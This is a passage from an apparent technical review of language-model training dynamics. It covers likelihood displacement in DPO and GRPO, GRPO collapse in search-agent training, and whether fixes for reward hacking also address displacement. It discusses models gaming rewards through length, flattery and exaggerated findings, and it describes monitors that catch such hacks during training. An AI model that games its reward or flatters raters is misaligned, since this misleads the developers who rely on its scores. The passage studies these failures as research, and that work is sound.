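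Training barely raised the probability of many right answers, and in the DeepSeek model a significant share of them became less likely. When the researchers left out the part of the update that lowers the probability of wrong answers, the gains grew several-fold on many questions. Nothing else in the update changed, so this is good evidence that the omitted part had limited them. The result is familiar from DPO, but the reward here was a check of the final answer, which is very close to what the developer wants. Displacement can therefore occur without the flawed reward signal that reward hacking requires by definition.

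The wrong answers involved were often nearly right. In one example, the question was how many prime numbers below 30 are also odd. An incorrect attempt listed the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of such an attempt, including the correct steps it shares with the right answers. Another case does involve a flaw in the reward, because the checker marked a correct answer as wrong for being in the wrong format.

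The paper also extends Razin and colleagues' theory to groups of answers. Like CHES, its score compares hidden embeddings, but it keeps the coefficients that CHES sets to 1. Among 57 questions for the DeepSeek model, the ten with the highest scores included five of the ten whose correct answers gained the least likelihood or lost the most; fewer than two would be expected by chance. Among 47 questions for the Qwen mathematics model, the overlap was six of ten. The similarity between good and bad answers seems to matter in reinforcement learning too.

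Removing the downward push entirely is not a good remedy, since it lowered the Qwen mathematics model's average on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. The researchers instead weakened the push only on the tokens in wrong answers that were predicted to do the most harm to right ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives a reason for targeting wrong answers: tokens in right answers can also hold other right answers back, but weakening them would remove the direct push they provide. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO in five comparisons, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. These gains are fragile, because in the 3-billion-parameter model, five more correct answers on a set of 40 problems account for the entire gain.

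### From displacement to collapse

Several of the same researchers later linked displacement to a much more serious failure. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and 7B to answer factual questions with a search engine. With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

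Before the collapse, the reward at first rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. From about step 60 to step 120, that likelihood declined slowly and the reward kept rising. After step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training broke down. In a test on single questions with the 3-billion-parameter model, one update at this late stage lowered the likelihood of correct responses in more than half of the cases.

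Searching increases the overlap between good and bad attempts. An attempt usually begins with a search query, and by step 140 about 60% of failed attempts began with a query that found the same documents as a successful attempt's query. GRPO lowered the likelihood of those good queries along with the wrong answers that followed. The search engine also returns text unlike anything the model would write, and the model is less sure of what to write after it. Unlikely tokens produce larger updates, which lower the likelihood further. Eventually the model wrote random tokens in place of its first query.

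The researchers added a penalty for lost likelihood. In attempts that scored at least as well as the group average, it applies only to the tokens responsible for a fall in a step's total likelihood. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training no longer collapsed. With a weight of 0.01, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model still collapsed, but at about training step 220 instead of step 200. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

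| Model | GRPO, best checkpoint before collapse | GRPO with likelihood penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6% | 48.3% |

(A version with a weaker penalty on the final answer raised the first model to 44.0%.)

These are large gains, and the effect of the weight supports the idea that lost likelihood contributes to the collapse, but it doesn't prove that lost likelihood starts it. The penalty also holds the model close to its previous version, and anything that slows training might delay a collapse. Other researchers have attributed similar collapses to a mismatch between how the software generates text and how it computes probabilities in training. The comparison is also inexact, since the GRPO scores come from an earlier paper that allowed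 one more round of searching.

The curves show how this failure differs from reward hacking, in which the reward stays high while real performance suffers. In these runs, reward and performance rose together for about 120 steps, then fell together. Correct responses lost likelihood during the rise, presumably because the model was spreading its probability over more ways of answering correctly. A developer watching only the reward would miss a successful hack but would have seen this collapse, though too late to prevent it.

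*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports a related problem in runs that reuse old samples. GRPO normally uses clipping, which stops further updates on a sample from pushing down a token in a poor answer once that token has lost a set fraction of its probability. With looser clipping, the model learned more from old samples, but training could keep suppressing the same poor answers until it collapsed. The paper's method therefore blocks later updates once tokens have become much less likely. This evidence concerns the likelihood of bad answers, not good ones, so it supports the displacement account only indirectly. It is still relevant to DPO, which also trains on a fixed set of responses but has no clipping.

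Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could in principle distinguish hacking, where a trait spreads because it earns reward, from displacement, where it spreads as a side effect of training on other text. However, the framework is for reinforcement learning, and the clearest cases of catastrophic displacement come from DPO.

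### Whether one fix serves both

Keeping the model close to its starting point helps with both displacement and over-optimisation. IPO led to less over-optimisation in the Pythia models, and in Mouiche and Bahi's trial it nearly stopped the fall in the probability of preferred responses. Raising β or stopping training early works in much the same way, but all these methods also limit what the model can learn.

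More specific remedies carry over poorly between reward hacking and displacement. Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty to DPO for long answers, a well-known hack, in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Win rates improved after correction for length, but over-optimisation remained. Quality still rose and then fell with distance from the reference model, and the decline may even have worsened. An SFT term, which is used against displacement, protects the preferred response whatever its faults, so if raters chose an answer because it flattered them, the term makes flattery more likely. Pipano and colleagues greatly reduced displacement with SquaredPO, yet its MT-Bench scores were only slightly better than DPO's in coding, worse in science and technical subjects, and otherwise about the same.

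Most remedies for reward hacking change what the training rewards. Rosu and Wang replaced their scores with a judge that compared two investigations of the same model, and added models with nothing hidden to find, which kept false alarms rare. This removes the incentive to exaggerate but leaves the same overlap between good and bad investigations, from which displacement would arise.

When a monitor detects a hack during training, the method of Hu and colleagues confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of weights, which are deleted afterwards. In small models this prevented even some hacks that the monitor had missed. But the method depends on the bad behaviour appearing in training, where a monitor can catch at least part of it. Under DPO the model generates no responses during training, and the harmful answers that displacement makes more likely need not appear anywhere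 in the data.

The more common approach of penalising detected hacks could add to displacement. If a hack shares most of its steps with an honest attempt, the theory of lazy displacement predicts that the penalty will make the honest steps less likely too, though this is only a prediction. Repairs to unstable search training carry a similar risk. Other groups have stabilised this training by rewarding each step, using known source documents or a judge model, but *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* warns that such extra rewards give the model more to hack. The paper's own penalty on lost likelihood leaves the reward unchanged, so it at least adds no new score for the model to exploit.
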